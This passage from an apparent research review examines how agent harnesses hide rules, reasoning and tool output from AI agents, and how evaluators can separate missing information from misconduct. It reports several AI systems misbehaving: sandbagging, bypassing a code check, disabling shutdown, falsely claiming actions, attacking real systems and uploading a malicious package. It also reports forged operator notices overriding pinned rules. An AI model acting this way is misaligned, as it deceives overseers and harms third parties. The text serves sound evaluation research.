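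The summaries nevertheless lost rules. ProgramBench forbids agents from copying the original program, using the internet or submitting work that isn't original. These three rules appear only in the first message, so they survive compaction only if the summary repeats them. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

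The losses build up because each new summary starts from the previous one. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, so about 69% survived. If every rule had that same independent chance of surviving each round, only 2–3% (0.69¹⁰) would remain after ten rounds. About 36% actually remained, probably because the average combines very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

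Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to where the information is stored. An agent that forgets its progress can read the files it has written, which also show much of what it is supposed to build. But the ban on using the internet appears only in the conversation. The score measures the finished program, so it can be equally high whether the agent wrote the code or copied it, and breaking a rule might even raise it.

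The same pattern appeared in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The researchers extracted 269 user instructions and checked whether each one appeared in the next summary. The summaries dropped 6.2% of instructions about what to build, 35.9% of instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. They were about six times as likely to drop a prohibition as a requested feature.

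Overall, these summaries kept 81% of the instructions, far more than the 17% that Wang and colleagues measured. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The 17% comes mostly from smaller open models and includes inserted instructions unrelated to the work, whereas many of the programmers' instructions described the product itself.

If a summary omits a rule that the agent breaks, the omission didn't necessarily cause the violation. In the ProgramBench runs, the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so the loss of a rule can't have started the cheating. Salle and colleagues point out that the violation could even cause the omission, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less inclined to repeat it in a summary. Their study shows what compaction removed, but the experiments that restored a rule give better evidence of its effect on behaviour.

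### Storing the rules separately

A harness can store rules separately so that they aren't lost in summaries. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attached to the summary after every compaction. The list kept 90–95% of the inserted instructions. The share of compliant choices rose from about 54%, which is close to chance for a choice between two actions, to between 93% and 96%.

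Chen tested a similar method called constraint pinning, in which the harness copies each rule word for word into every new context. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, and pinning added about 47 tokens per compaction. Agents with pinned rules did not refuse too much either, completing 99% of requests in a test of permitted actions such as emailing a colleague inside the company.

Both methods depend on recognising a rule. The small model in the first study missed some instructions, especially those about what actions the agent could take. Pinning also requires a rule that the harness can quote, so it doesn't help with unwritten expectations.

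A list of rules can also go out of date. If a user says "don't delete anything yet" and later gives permission, a harness that only adds to the list may keep enforcing the first instruction. But if any later message can cancel a rule, someone could forge a cancellation. When Chen added a fake operator notice that the pinned rules had been replaced, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override reduced this only to 10%. A reliable fix would need a way to update rules outside the conversation, where others could not forge changes.

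### When the harness discards reasoning

An agent can also lose history without compaction. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and some harnesses delete those steps before the next turn. In April 2025, the AI research lab Transluce suggested that this deletion might contribute to false statements by OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Transluce reported that o3 often claimed to have taken actions that were impossible in the test, such as running code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, it defended them with elaborate stories, for example that it had run the code on a laptop outside the chat.

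Human testers and automated agents produced more than a thousand conversations, which were searched for surprising behaviour. The researchers found similar claims from o1 and o3-mini, two other OpenAI reasoning models. They proposed several possible causes, including ordinary hallucination, a tendency to accept what the user assumes, and training that rewards correct answers without rewarding honesty about how the model found them. A model trained with tools might also behave as if it still had them when they are no longer available.

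The missing reasoning was another possible cause. If a user asks how the model reached an earlier answer, the steps that produced it are no longer in the agent view, so the model can either admit this or invent a plausible explanation. Transluce did not test this cause by repeating the same conversations with the reasoning kept.

Deleting o3's reasoning after each reply might explain why it defended its earlier claim to have run code, but not why it first made that claim, because the reasoning for that reply was still available to it at the time.

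### Can a model stay consistent without its earlier reasoning?

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), models had to choose a secret word and let another player guess its letters. If a model chooses the word in its reasoning and the harness then deletes that reasoning, the model can no longer see the word.

Removing part of an agent's history can make different situations look identical to it, a problem called aliasing. Suppose an agent has chosen a secret word in a guessing game, the visible conversation fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The right answer is yes if the word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". If the agent receives only the visible conversation, it sees the same text in both cases, so its answer can't depend on the word it originally chose.

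After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. They asked one copy of the model to reveal its secret word and asked the others whether particular words were the secret. A consistent model would confirm the revealed word and reject the rest. Across four open models, with 50 games each, 2–12% of games were consistent when the harness deleted the model's reasoning, compared with 82–98% when the harness kept it.

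Keeping the reasoning did not always help this much. In a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, the rate rose from 2% to 66% for one model but only from 12% to 16% for another.

Without its earlier reasoning, the larger gpt-oss model often confirmed several different words as its secret, while the smaller one tended to deny them all. An evaluator reading only the visible conversation might call both models dishonest, although neither could see the word it was supposed to report.

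This supports part of Transluce's suggestion, since it shows that deleting reasoning can make a model give false answers about its own earlier choices. It doesn't show that this happened with o3, because Baldelli and colleagues tested different models, and tested whether they could keep a secret rather than whether they would falsely claim to have used a tool.

### How much does earlier reasoning matter to other tasks?

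For tasks that don't depend on a secret, the effect varies widely between models. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on tasks with several requests and many tool calls. They deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns but kept the agent's actions and their results.

Baichuan-M2-32B succeeded on 51.8% of tasks with its reasoning and 0.5% without it. Five other models changed by about 3 points or less. One weak model improved from 0.9% to 4.9%. Size didn't predict the result, since two other 32-billion-parameter models barely changed.

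Success rates also hid some odd behaviour. On one task, Qwen3-8B still reached the right result but needed 410 tool calls instead of 6. When Li and colleagues deleted only the first 40% of another model's reasoning, that model repeated an identical call in 66.4% of sessions, up from 16.8%. In one session it listed the same folder 418 times. The agent had lost the reasoning that explained what it was doing, but a viewer might interpret the repetition as an obsession with the folder.

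Other results are equally mixed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning improved Qwen3-8B by roughly 3–5% on a benchmark where Li and colleagues had found almost no effect. The difference suggests that the effect depends on details of the setup as well as the model. Salle and colleagues removed reasoning before each compaction, which lowered GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not harm Claude Opus 4.6. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), keeping earlier reasoning lowered the average result in three of four conversation tasks.

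The average effects may be small partly because models can often redo the reasoning they lose. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave agents a file system in which background events locked and unlocked files. Each event named the file but not its new state, so the agent had to work out the state from the history. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts. When it reasoned before each action, the rate fell to about 2%, even if the harness deleted all its earlier reasoning.

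Keeping the reasoning helped more in longer episodes, where it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. But the notes could also become outdated, as when the agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked and an event then locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning in such cases, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases if the harness had kept its notes and in 10 of 75 if it had not. Either a full or a missing history can therefore make an agent appear to disregard a rule.

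### What current systems keep

Whether a model receives its earlier reasoning depends on the model, the provider and the type of task. Mouseli and Moayedi say that the standard chat templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning by default. DeepSeek-v4-Flash keeps it only when the conversation involves tools, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*. Li and colleagues say that OpenAI encrypts the reasoning but lets developers carry it between turns, and that requests passed from one company's model to another's commonly lose it altogether.

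The amount of history an agent keeps can change without any change to the model. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to delete older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. It was meant to do this once, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

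According to InfoQ (2026), Claude kept working but remembered less and less about why it had chosen its approach. Researchers who studied long Claude Code sessions in those two weeks could have mistaken the effects for a flaw in the model. If they had asked the agent to justify an earlier decision, a made-up answer might have looked like an attempt to hide its real motive.

### Tool output that never arrives

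A harness can also shorten a command's output before the model receives it. Suppose an agent runs software tests that print 60,000 characters, and the harness passes on only the first 5,000 and the last 5,000. If an error message is equally likely to appear anywhere in the log, the agent has about a one in six chance of receiving it.

In practice, whether the agent sees a failure is rarely random. Many test programs print the number of failures at the end, so the agent will see it if the harness keeps the end of the log, but never if the harness keeps only the beginning. If the number is cut and the agent reports that it found no failures, an evaluator with the complete log might record the report as a lie.

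Whether the harness marks the cut affects how we should judge the agent. A note such as "output truncated" gives the agent a reason to rerun the command and read the missing part, so confidently reporting success without doing so would be careless at best. Without a note, the agent may have no way to tell a shortened log from a complete one.

The agent has had a chance to use old output before it is removed, unlike output that is cut before the agent sees it. Salle and colleagues tested a method that was much like Anthropic's context editing but kept about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. Scores on PaperBench stayed close to those with ordinary compaction. The agent could often recover what it had lost by rereading a file or rerunning a command.

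That result is little evidence about honesty, because an agent that reports an old test score from memory after the harness has cleared the output may get the number wrong without lowering its own final score.

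## How can one tell an agent that cannot see from one that does not care?

When an agent walks past an object or breaks a rule, there are three broad explanations for why that signal had so little influence:

- The signal was absent from the agent view.
- The signal was present but unused. The agent failed to recognise it, or recognised it but had no reason to act on it.
- The signal was used but overridden. It made the action less likely, but something else outweighed it.

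These explanations predict different results when the experimenter changes what the agent receives. Suppose a user tells an agent not to enter red squares. The experimenter runs the agent with the squares clearly shown, with the ordinary pipeline, and with the squares deleted from its view. The table gives invented rates at which the agent enters a red square.

| Explanation | Clearly shown | Ordinary pipeline | Deleted |
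|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, but the agent would avoid squares it could see | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Present, but the agent doesn't recognise them | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Present and recognised, but the agent has no reason to avoid them | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Used, but often overridden by the appeal of a shorter route | 25% | 25% | 40% |

The experimenter can't distinguish the top two rows by behaviour alone, and also has to compare the agent's views with and without the squares. If the views are identical, the signal was absent. Rates of 40% throughout are also inconclusive, because an agent that could not see the squares, and would not have avoided them if it could, would produce the same numbers.

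If the pipeline shows the squares only some of the time, the expected rate is a weighted average:

r_ordinary = v · r_shown + (1 − v) · r_deleted

Here v is the visibility rate. With v = 75% and the rates in the top row, the agent should enter red squares about 14% of the time (0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 40%). If it entered them 30% of the time, squares missing from its view could not fully explain this, unless they tended to go missing where the agent was most tempted to enter them.

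### Restoring the signal

Restoring the signal while changing nothing else gives the most direct evidence. In the compaction experiments, for example, violations fell when a lost rule was put back into an agent's summary.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed several other things when they repaired the maze, and they trained new agents, so their results don't show how much of the original behaviour came from invisible lines. A cleaner test would keep the original agents and mazes and redraw only the objects that had vanished from the 64×64 image. To find out how the missing lines had affected learning, one would also have to retrain the agents on the repaired images.

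One test is to restore the signal to the agent's view without changing anything else. If the agent then behaves differently, the faulty view was at least part of the cause, though the signal may have been obscured rather than absent. If its behaviour stays the same, the agent may be indifferent to the signal, or it may be unable to use it in the restored form.

The position of a restored instruction can affect whether a language model follows it. Anthropic measured this in 2026 while investigating Claude Mythos 5, a model that had attacked real computer systems during a hacking exercise. Researchers replayed parts of the session with an added reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was at the end of its context, in 40% when it came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder.

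An experimenter who restores a lost rule as a final message may be measuring the effect of a fresh reminder as well as that of the rule itself. Putting the rule back in its original place avoids this.

### Finding the chance rate

Replacing an object with an invisible one shows how often the agent would reach it by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek obtained their 20% baseline this way, and the invisible-coin comparison in CoinRun works on the same principle.

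If the agent reaches the visible object more or less often than the invisible one, it must have received the signal and used it, since nothing else differs. Reaching it less often suggests avoidance. If the rates are equal, either the object was absent from the agent view or the agent didn't use it, and the test can't distinguish these cases. The test also needs about 290 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in how often the agent reaches the object.

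Counting choices can miss a signal that the agent used but overrode. If a warning lowers the probability of deletion from 99% to 70%, the agent will still usually delete the folder. Comparing the probabilities themselves is more sensitive. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, did this for vision-language models with the following measure:

VSI = KL( f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x_σ, q) )

The model is given a question and an image, first with the image intact and then with the relevant region blurred. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of output probabilities is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. Across six models and three tests, blurring left the output almost unchanged (a VSI below 0.05) for 40–97% of questions.

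### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that experimenters train to detect a feature, such as whether a maze contains a red line. They can train it on the agent view or on the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally.

If a probe on the agent view reliably detects the line in new mazes, preprocessing has not removed it. A failed probe is less conclusive, as with the learned image codes, because the probe may be too weak to detect the line. If a probe on the network's activations succeeds, the information reached that part of the network, but the policy may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later steps never access.

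Researchers often prefer simple probes, such as linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of activations. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), they tend to think a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex probe might infer features the network doesn't use.

Zhang's results show that a linear probe can detect blurring that hardly affects a model's output. He selected 83 questions for which blurring the image barely changed one model's output, then trained linear probes on the part of each model that processes images. The probes distinguished blurred from clean images 72–79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Blurring changed the models' most likely answer for only 2–11% of the questions.

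This is good evidence that detectable information can go unused, but weaker evidence of a fault. Zhang chose the questions because one model's output had barely moved, so we should expect few changed answers, at least from that model. Also, the probes detected the blur, not the fact each question was about. An unchanged answer can also be correct. On one test, a model got only 10.5% of answers wrong in the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive.

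In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) probed for the answer itself, using 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changed a count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the original pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In about half of the cases where it gave the familiar number instead of the true one, a probe could read the true count from the middle of the network.

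The researchers then tested which internal states affected the answer. They ran the model on an original picture but replaced the model's internal state at one layer with its state from the edited picture. Swaps in the middle of the network had little effect, while swaps near the end moved the output towards the true count. The information the probe found in the middle layers was therefore not enough to change the answer.

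On average, the edit moved the final output slightly towards the true count, but rarely far enough to change the answer. This fits an overridden signal better than an unused one. A learned expectation that ostriches have two legs apparently overrode it, so an overridden signal doesn't always mean there is a competing goal.

### Saliency maps suggest explanations but don't test them

Saliency maps, like those of the Pong agents, highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. If a map highlights an object, something at that position probably influences the network, though not necessarily in the way a viewer assumes. If the map doesn't highlight the object, the object may be missing from the network's input, the network may not use it, or the method may have missed its influence.

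In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, the player can dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. A map of one agent highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. But when they moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlighting did not follow the tunnel and depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

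A saliency map can also stay nearly the same while behaviour changes. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as prominent on the map as the player's character. Replacing the score with random numbers made the agent play worse, but the score remained about as prominent as before. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish what causes an agent's behaviour.

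Newer tools that describe a language model's activations in words have a similar weakness. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. They had already run the edited prompts, so they knew the answers. The agent predicted no better with any of three activation-reading tools than from the transcript alone.

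The tools usually produced descriptions of both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never of a causal link between them. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may be more useful for complex ones. Until someone shows that they are, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on the tools' output as only suggestive.

### Model forensics

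In 2026, researchers began to use the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model did something worrying. *Model Incrimination* describes a two-step method, tried in six environments. The researchers read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then changed the prompt or environment to test them. Because the reasoning may not reflect the real cause and nobody knows the true motive, they looked for independent experiments that supported the same conclusion.

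*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which the open model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software project. The check blocked the model's work because the code already contained errors. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check without fixing them all, and its reasoning often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work. The workarounds became less common as the researchers reduced the number of errors. When the researchers asked the model about the situation from an outsider's point of view, it never said that the errors should be left alone. Both results suggest that the model was avoiding effort rather than misunderstanding the task.

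The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check, and expected that a model with something to hide would choose a narrow review more often. It didn't, but they treat this as weak evidence of innocence because the model might have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice.

The same work lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over solving the problems. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing invented, defamatory claims about Anthropic and made up different results. Anthropic's investigation found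 that the model had interpreted the claims as an attempt to manipulate it, and that its training had taught it to ignore such attempts.

Most of the ten cases involve ambiguous instructions or a misreading of the situation, and none involves a signal that preprocessing had removed. They show that innocent explanations are common, but not how often preprocessing is the cause.

The forensics researchers also built two cases whose records end with a payment to the same wrong address. In both, an agent has to pay back a friend whose email address contains "thompson". In the first, the agent also has a hidden task to send money to an almost identical address spelled "thompsom", and it knowingly does so. For the second, the researchers let an agent pay the friend normally, then changed every "thompson" in its context to "thompsom", which left the agent with no sign that the address was wrong.

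An evaluator who had only the payment record could not tell the two agents apart, but restoring the correct spelling should reveal the difference. An agent without the hidden task should then pay the friend, while an agent with it should still send money to the wrong address.

### The dispute over o3

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a capable, misaligned model is likely to act where it has plausible deniability. An investigation that accepts any innocent explanation would therefore clear the models it most needs to catch.

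This worry led to a public dispute about sandbagging. In the disputed test, a model takes a maths exam and finds a document stating that if it scores above 50%, its developers will remove its knowledge of arithmetic instead of deploying it. Some models then deliberately give wrong answers. The forensics researchers found that DeepSeek R1 often took the document as an instruction to do badly.

The researchers made two sets of edits to correct this impression without telling the model to do well. One removed a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, and made the document longer and less like an instruction. The other moved the warning into a log of deleted text, which implied that the developers had not meant the model to see it. Sandbagging largely vanished in R1 and in OpenAI's o3, and the researchers initially wrote that confusion fully explained the sandbagging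 in both models.

A researcher who had worked on earlier o3 experiments objected that confusion could not explain the wider evidence. In those experiments, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. If o3 had taken a warning about high scores as a request for low ones, it should have underperformed in both cases. The forensics researchers replied that the prompt's mention of deployment might make only the deployment warnings confusing. The critic then showed that without that mention, o3 still often underperformed only when the consequences affected it.

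The forensics researchers accepted that these results answered that objection, and that their original conclusion about o3 had been too strong. They still thought their edits were evidence of confusion in their own version of the test. The critic disagreed because some combination of edits can almost always make bad behaviour disappear. He claimed only that confusion doesn't explain all of o3's sandbagging, and the evidence supports that claim. The edits show that the behaviour depended on the wording, which could be true of a confused model or of one that was sandbagging in order to be deployed.

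It is easier to check whether an agent could see a rule than whether it was confused, because a complete record of the agent's view shows whether the rule was there, whatever the agent says. If the rule is missing, an evaluator should also check who removed it, since an agent that writes its own summaries can influence its own view.

### When the evidence was in view

The hacking incidents show how an innocent explanation can prove wrong when examined more closely. The evaluators had told the Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

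In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

The agent view contained evidence that the internet was real. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool output on its own, judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In the original session, the model's reasoning clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

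Anthropic then replayed the session from just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the system was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time in both conditions. This is hard to explain if the model just hadn't noticed that the target might be real.

The evaluators' false statement probably still contributed. When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

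In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 really was missing information, because the prompt did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic still considers the original attack reckless, because the model almost never questioned its assumption or tried to check it.

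## Which checks before an experiment would catch these faults?

After the hacking incidents, Anthropic had to reconstruct what its models could have known. Experimenters can do much of this work before a test, when it is easier and nobody has yet drawn a conclusion from the agent's behaviour. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Recording the settings takes almost no effort but comes last, because the record should describe the setup the experiment finally uses.

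### Save the exact input

For a game-playing agent, the experimenter saves the numbers that enter the network and turns them back into a picture, enlarging each pixel into a plain block so that smoothing doesn't hide the lost detail. If the agent receives a stack of images, the experimenter should save all of them. For a language model, the experimenter decodes the complete prompt from its tokens and leaves in the template's special markers. Comparing a few of these inputs with what a human sees takes minutes and can reveal missing objects, dropped system messages and rules that were left out of a summary.

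The copy of the input should be made at the last possible point, because the input can still change after the experimenter's software sends it. For example, Anthropic's image guide says that Claude receives only the first frame of an animated GIF, so the saved file would include frames that the model never received. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark, the harness and the model provider each supply part of an agent's input, which can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

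It also helps to save what the environment produced. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that finds the causes of computer faults by reading Linux records. The agent's harness cut tool results at a fixed length, which affected 3,827 of 11,189 results. When it cut a result, a list near the end reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls, while the list next to it did so in 99.3%.

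The agent diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults when the evidence was in the early list, and 0 to 24 when it was in the late one. The researchers had attributed this gap to a limit of the operating system's records. Their later experiments did not settle how much of the gap the cuts caused. A log of what the harness delivered could not have revealed the problem, because the missing text never entered the log.

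### Have a person do the task from the agent view

A person who has not seen the full version tries the task using only the saved inputs. In a game, the person should also act at the agent's pace, with the same frame-skip. For a language-model agent, the person reads the prompt after compaction and answers a question such as "May you delete this email?"

Hafner's Doom study is a rare example of this check. People could play from the grey images and from images that showed only the difference between successive frames. Hafner mentions the test only in a caption and doesn't report how many people played or how well. His agents did not reach high scores, and the human test is some evidence that missing visual information was not the main reason.

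A narrower test would be more useful for checking a particular conclusion. To find out whether a person can tell health room entrances from weapon room entrances in the grey images, an experimenter could show someone ten entrances and ask which kind each is. Someone guessing would get all ten right only about once in 1,000 attempts.

People and networks perceive inputs differently, so neither result is conclusive. A person may miss a line only two brightness levels above its background that a network could learn to detect. A person can also easily read the letters in a word, while a language model has to infer them from tokens.

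### Count how often the signal is visible

The next step is to list every object or instruction that separates the goals under test and measure the visibility rate of each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this for the maze, using 100 random levels.

The rarer a fault is, the more levels the experimenter needs to inspect to find it. If a fault affects a share *p* of levels, the chance that none of *n* random levels has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault in 5% of levels, 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05, so inspecting 59 levels gives about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

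*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to decide how many transcripts to review, and allows for reviewers who overlook some faults. If a reviewer notices a share *s* of the faults, the chance of finding none becomes (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. The table gives the number of levels needed for a 95% chance of finding a fault.

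| Share of levels with the fault | Reviewer notices every fault | Reviewer misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 11 |
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

In the original maze, the line was missing about half of the time, so checking five saved images would have had a 97% chance of revealing the fault. Measuring how often a fault occurs takes more work than finding one example. Mohl and colleagues suggest about 200 transcripts, enough to estimate a rate below 10% to within 5 percentage points.

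This arithmetic holds only if the levels are independent. Fifty-nine frames from one episode all show the same maze, so they may reveal little more than a single frame.

For long tasks, the experimenter should count affected runs as well as affected observations. *TurnCost* (2026) reports that only 0.92% of 56,164 observations of coding agents contained a marker for cut text, but those with a marker came from 367 of the 600 runs. Someone who read 59 random observations would have had a 42% chance of seeing a marker, compared with 99% for someone who read five complete runs.

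Estimating how often a fault occurs requires a random sample, but a targeted search may find the fault sooner. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends looking at transcripts of different lengths and at those that contain tool errors or come close to a token limit. For images, the equivalent would be looking at those with the largest mazes or the smallest objects.

### Change one thing and compare the inputs

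Suppose *o*₁ is an image of a maze with a red line and *o*₂ is the same image without it. The experimenter runs both through the pipeline and subtracts the results:

Δ = φ(*o*₁) − φ(*o*₂)

If Δ is zero at every pixel, the pipeline has removed the line in that maze. Software can repeat this check on every test level without running the agent, so the experimenter doesn't need to sample levels for any object that can be switched on and off. With text, the experimenter can run the harness with and without a rule and compare the final prompts. If a model writes the summaries, their wording may vary between runs regardless of the rule, so searching each prompt for the rule is better.

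The comparison should cover each feature named in the conclusion. Before claiming that an agent chose colour over shape, an experimenter should also swap the red line for a red gem. If the two inputs are identical, the pipeline has preserved the colour but erased the shape.

Sehgal and colleagues replayed 864 saved tool results through their harness's old rule for truncating long results and a repaired version. The old rule damaged every result above the length limit, and the repaired rule damaged none. Only 2.5% of the calls were affected, which helps explain why ordinary inspection had missed the fault. Because the test needs no model, developers can run it automatically whenever they change the harness.

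This check is conclusive only when the inputs are identical, because a difference may be too small to matter. A difference of one brightness level would pass, as would a rule buried in a long prompt where the model rarely follows it.

The experimenter should also test whether the agent's actions change the environment as the harness indicates. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a mismatch in MedAgentBench, a test with simulated medical records. When the agent tries to write to a record, the harness returns a success message, but no record changes. The benchmark's designers chose and documented this simplification. But a safety evaluator who compared the agent's report with the unchanged records could conclude that the agent had lied, when it had only repeated the harness's false message.

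### Run a positive control and a blind control

In a positive control, an agent has to use the signal to succeed. For the maze, this could be an agent trained to reach red lines using the same 64×64 images. For a language model, it could be a request to repeat the warning on the screen. A blind control runs the test with the signal removed, and performance should fall to chance.

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, ran both controls before the main experiment, which tested whether a model could use a fact from earlier in a task to choose among ten options. When the harness repeated the fact just before the choice, the model was right in 160 of 160 episodes. When the harness withheld it, the model was right in 19 of 160 (11.9%), close to the 10% expected from guessing and below the 20% limit Lencevicius had set beforehand.

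The blind control was meant to catch leaks, such as a clue elsewhere in the text that gave away the answer. In one of the eight conditions, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 episodes without being given the fact. Guessing would produce a result that high in at least one condition about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a leak.

The controls made the main result easier to interpret. With its full history, the model answered correctly in all 200 episodes of one condition. When the harness kept only recent turns, the model was right in 15 of 200. When it could look the fact up again, it did so and was right every time, so it was evidently still pursuing the answer.

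A second model also passed both controls, but when the fact was missing, it chose no option. This is a reason to measure chance performance instead of assuming it. An evaluator who didn't know the fact was missing might call one model reckless and the other unhelpful, even though both lacked the same information.

A blind control can also be small. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), agents avoided repeating an earlier error in 9 of 9 cases when they could still see the error message, and repeated it in 9 of 9 when the message was hidden. Someone who read the message in the full log could have thought the second group was ignoring it.

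Blind controls can mislead if the agent can find the answer another way. Sehgal and colleagues expected their agent to fail when they reversed the order of the data, which made the harness cut the faulty program's name from every listing. The agent still named the program in 15 of 15 runs, because it was so active that it appeared at the top of other tables. But the agent made a median of 76 tool calls, compared with 53 in the repaired system, so experimenters should measure effort as well as success.

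A positive control shows that some agent can use the signal from the preprocessed view, but the agent under test may not have learned to use it. Training another agent for the control can also be expensive. Each language model needs its own control, because the same preprocessing can affect models differently. Salle and colleagues found that having a smaller model write the summaries lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points on one benchmark and left other models' scores unchanged.

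### Repeat the test with a second setting

If an agent's apparent goal changes when the experimenter changes the resolution, frame-skip, template or history limit, the conclusion depends on the pipeline. Testing a second resolution can double the training an experiment needs, because a network that accepts only one image size usually has to be changed and retrained.

The second setting should not hide the same signal as the first. If a game draws an object every second frame, for example, changing the frame skip from 4 to 3 would help, but changing it to 8 would not.

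Lencevicius shows how much a history setting can matter. On four games from ARC-AGI-3, the same model's scores differed by 63 points between the benchmark's two standard harnesses. One harness drops the oldest turns, while the other summarises them and also returns the model's earlier reasoning. Replacing dropped turns with summaries and inviting the model to take notes closed 86% of the gap. These figures are rough because each combination of harness and game had only one counted run.

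The compaction experiments showed that a score can stay the same even when information is lost. A repeated test should therefore measure the behaviour in question, such as whether the agent obeys the rule.

### Record versions and settings

The record should include library versions, the environment's full name, the resizing method, the frame-skip, reward clipping, the prompt template, the history limit, and the model and prompt that produce summaries. Castro recommends that researchers state explicitly how their software corresponds to the formal problem they claim to study. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) makes the related point that a language-model agent's score depends on the harness, the execution environment and the resource budget as well as the model.

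Other people can use a record to rerun the experiment and find a fault that the record alone doesn't reveal, as happened with the maze.

Settings can also be misleading, as with double frame-skipping, so it is safer to count the frames between two actions and record the number. For commercial models, the date is also worth recording, because a provider can change how much history a model receives without changing the model's name.

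### Which check would have caught each case?

| Case | Cheapest check | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Red line in the maze | Save agent views from five levels | Probably at least one image without the line |
| Maze agents that relied on one colour channel | Repeat the test with a green line | Many agents now choose the line |
| Lasers in Space Invaders | Save consecutive agent views from several episodes | The player is hit by a laser that is in none of the images |
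| Ghosts and pellets in Ms. Pac-Man | Save the rewards after clipping | +1 for either |
| Double frame-skipping | Count frames between actions | 16 instead of 4 |
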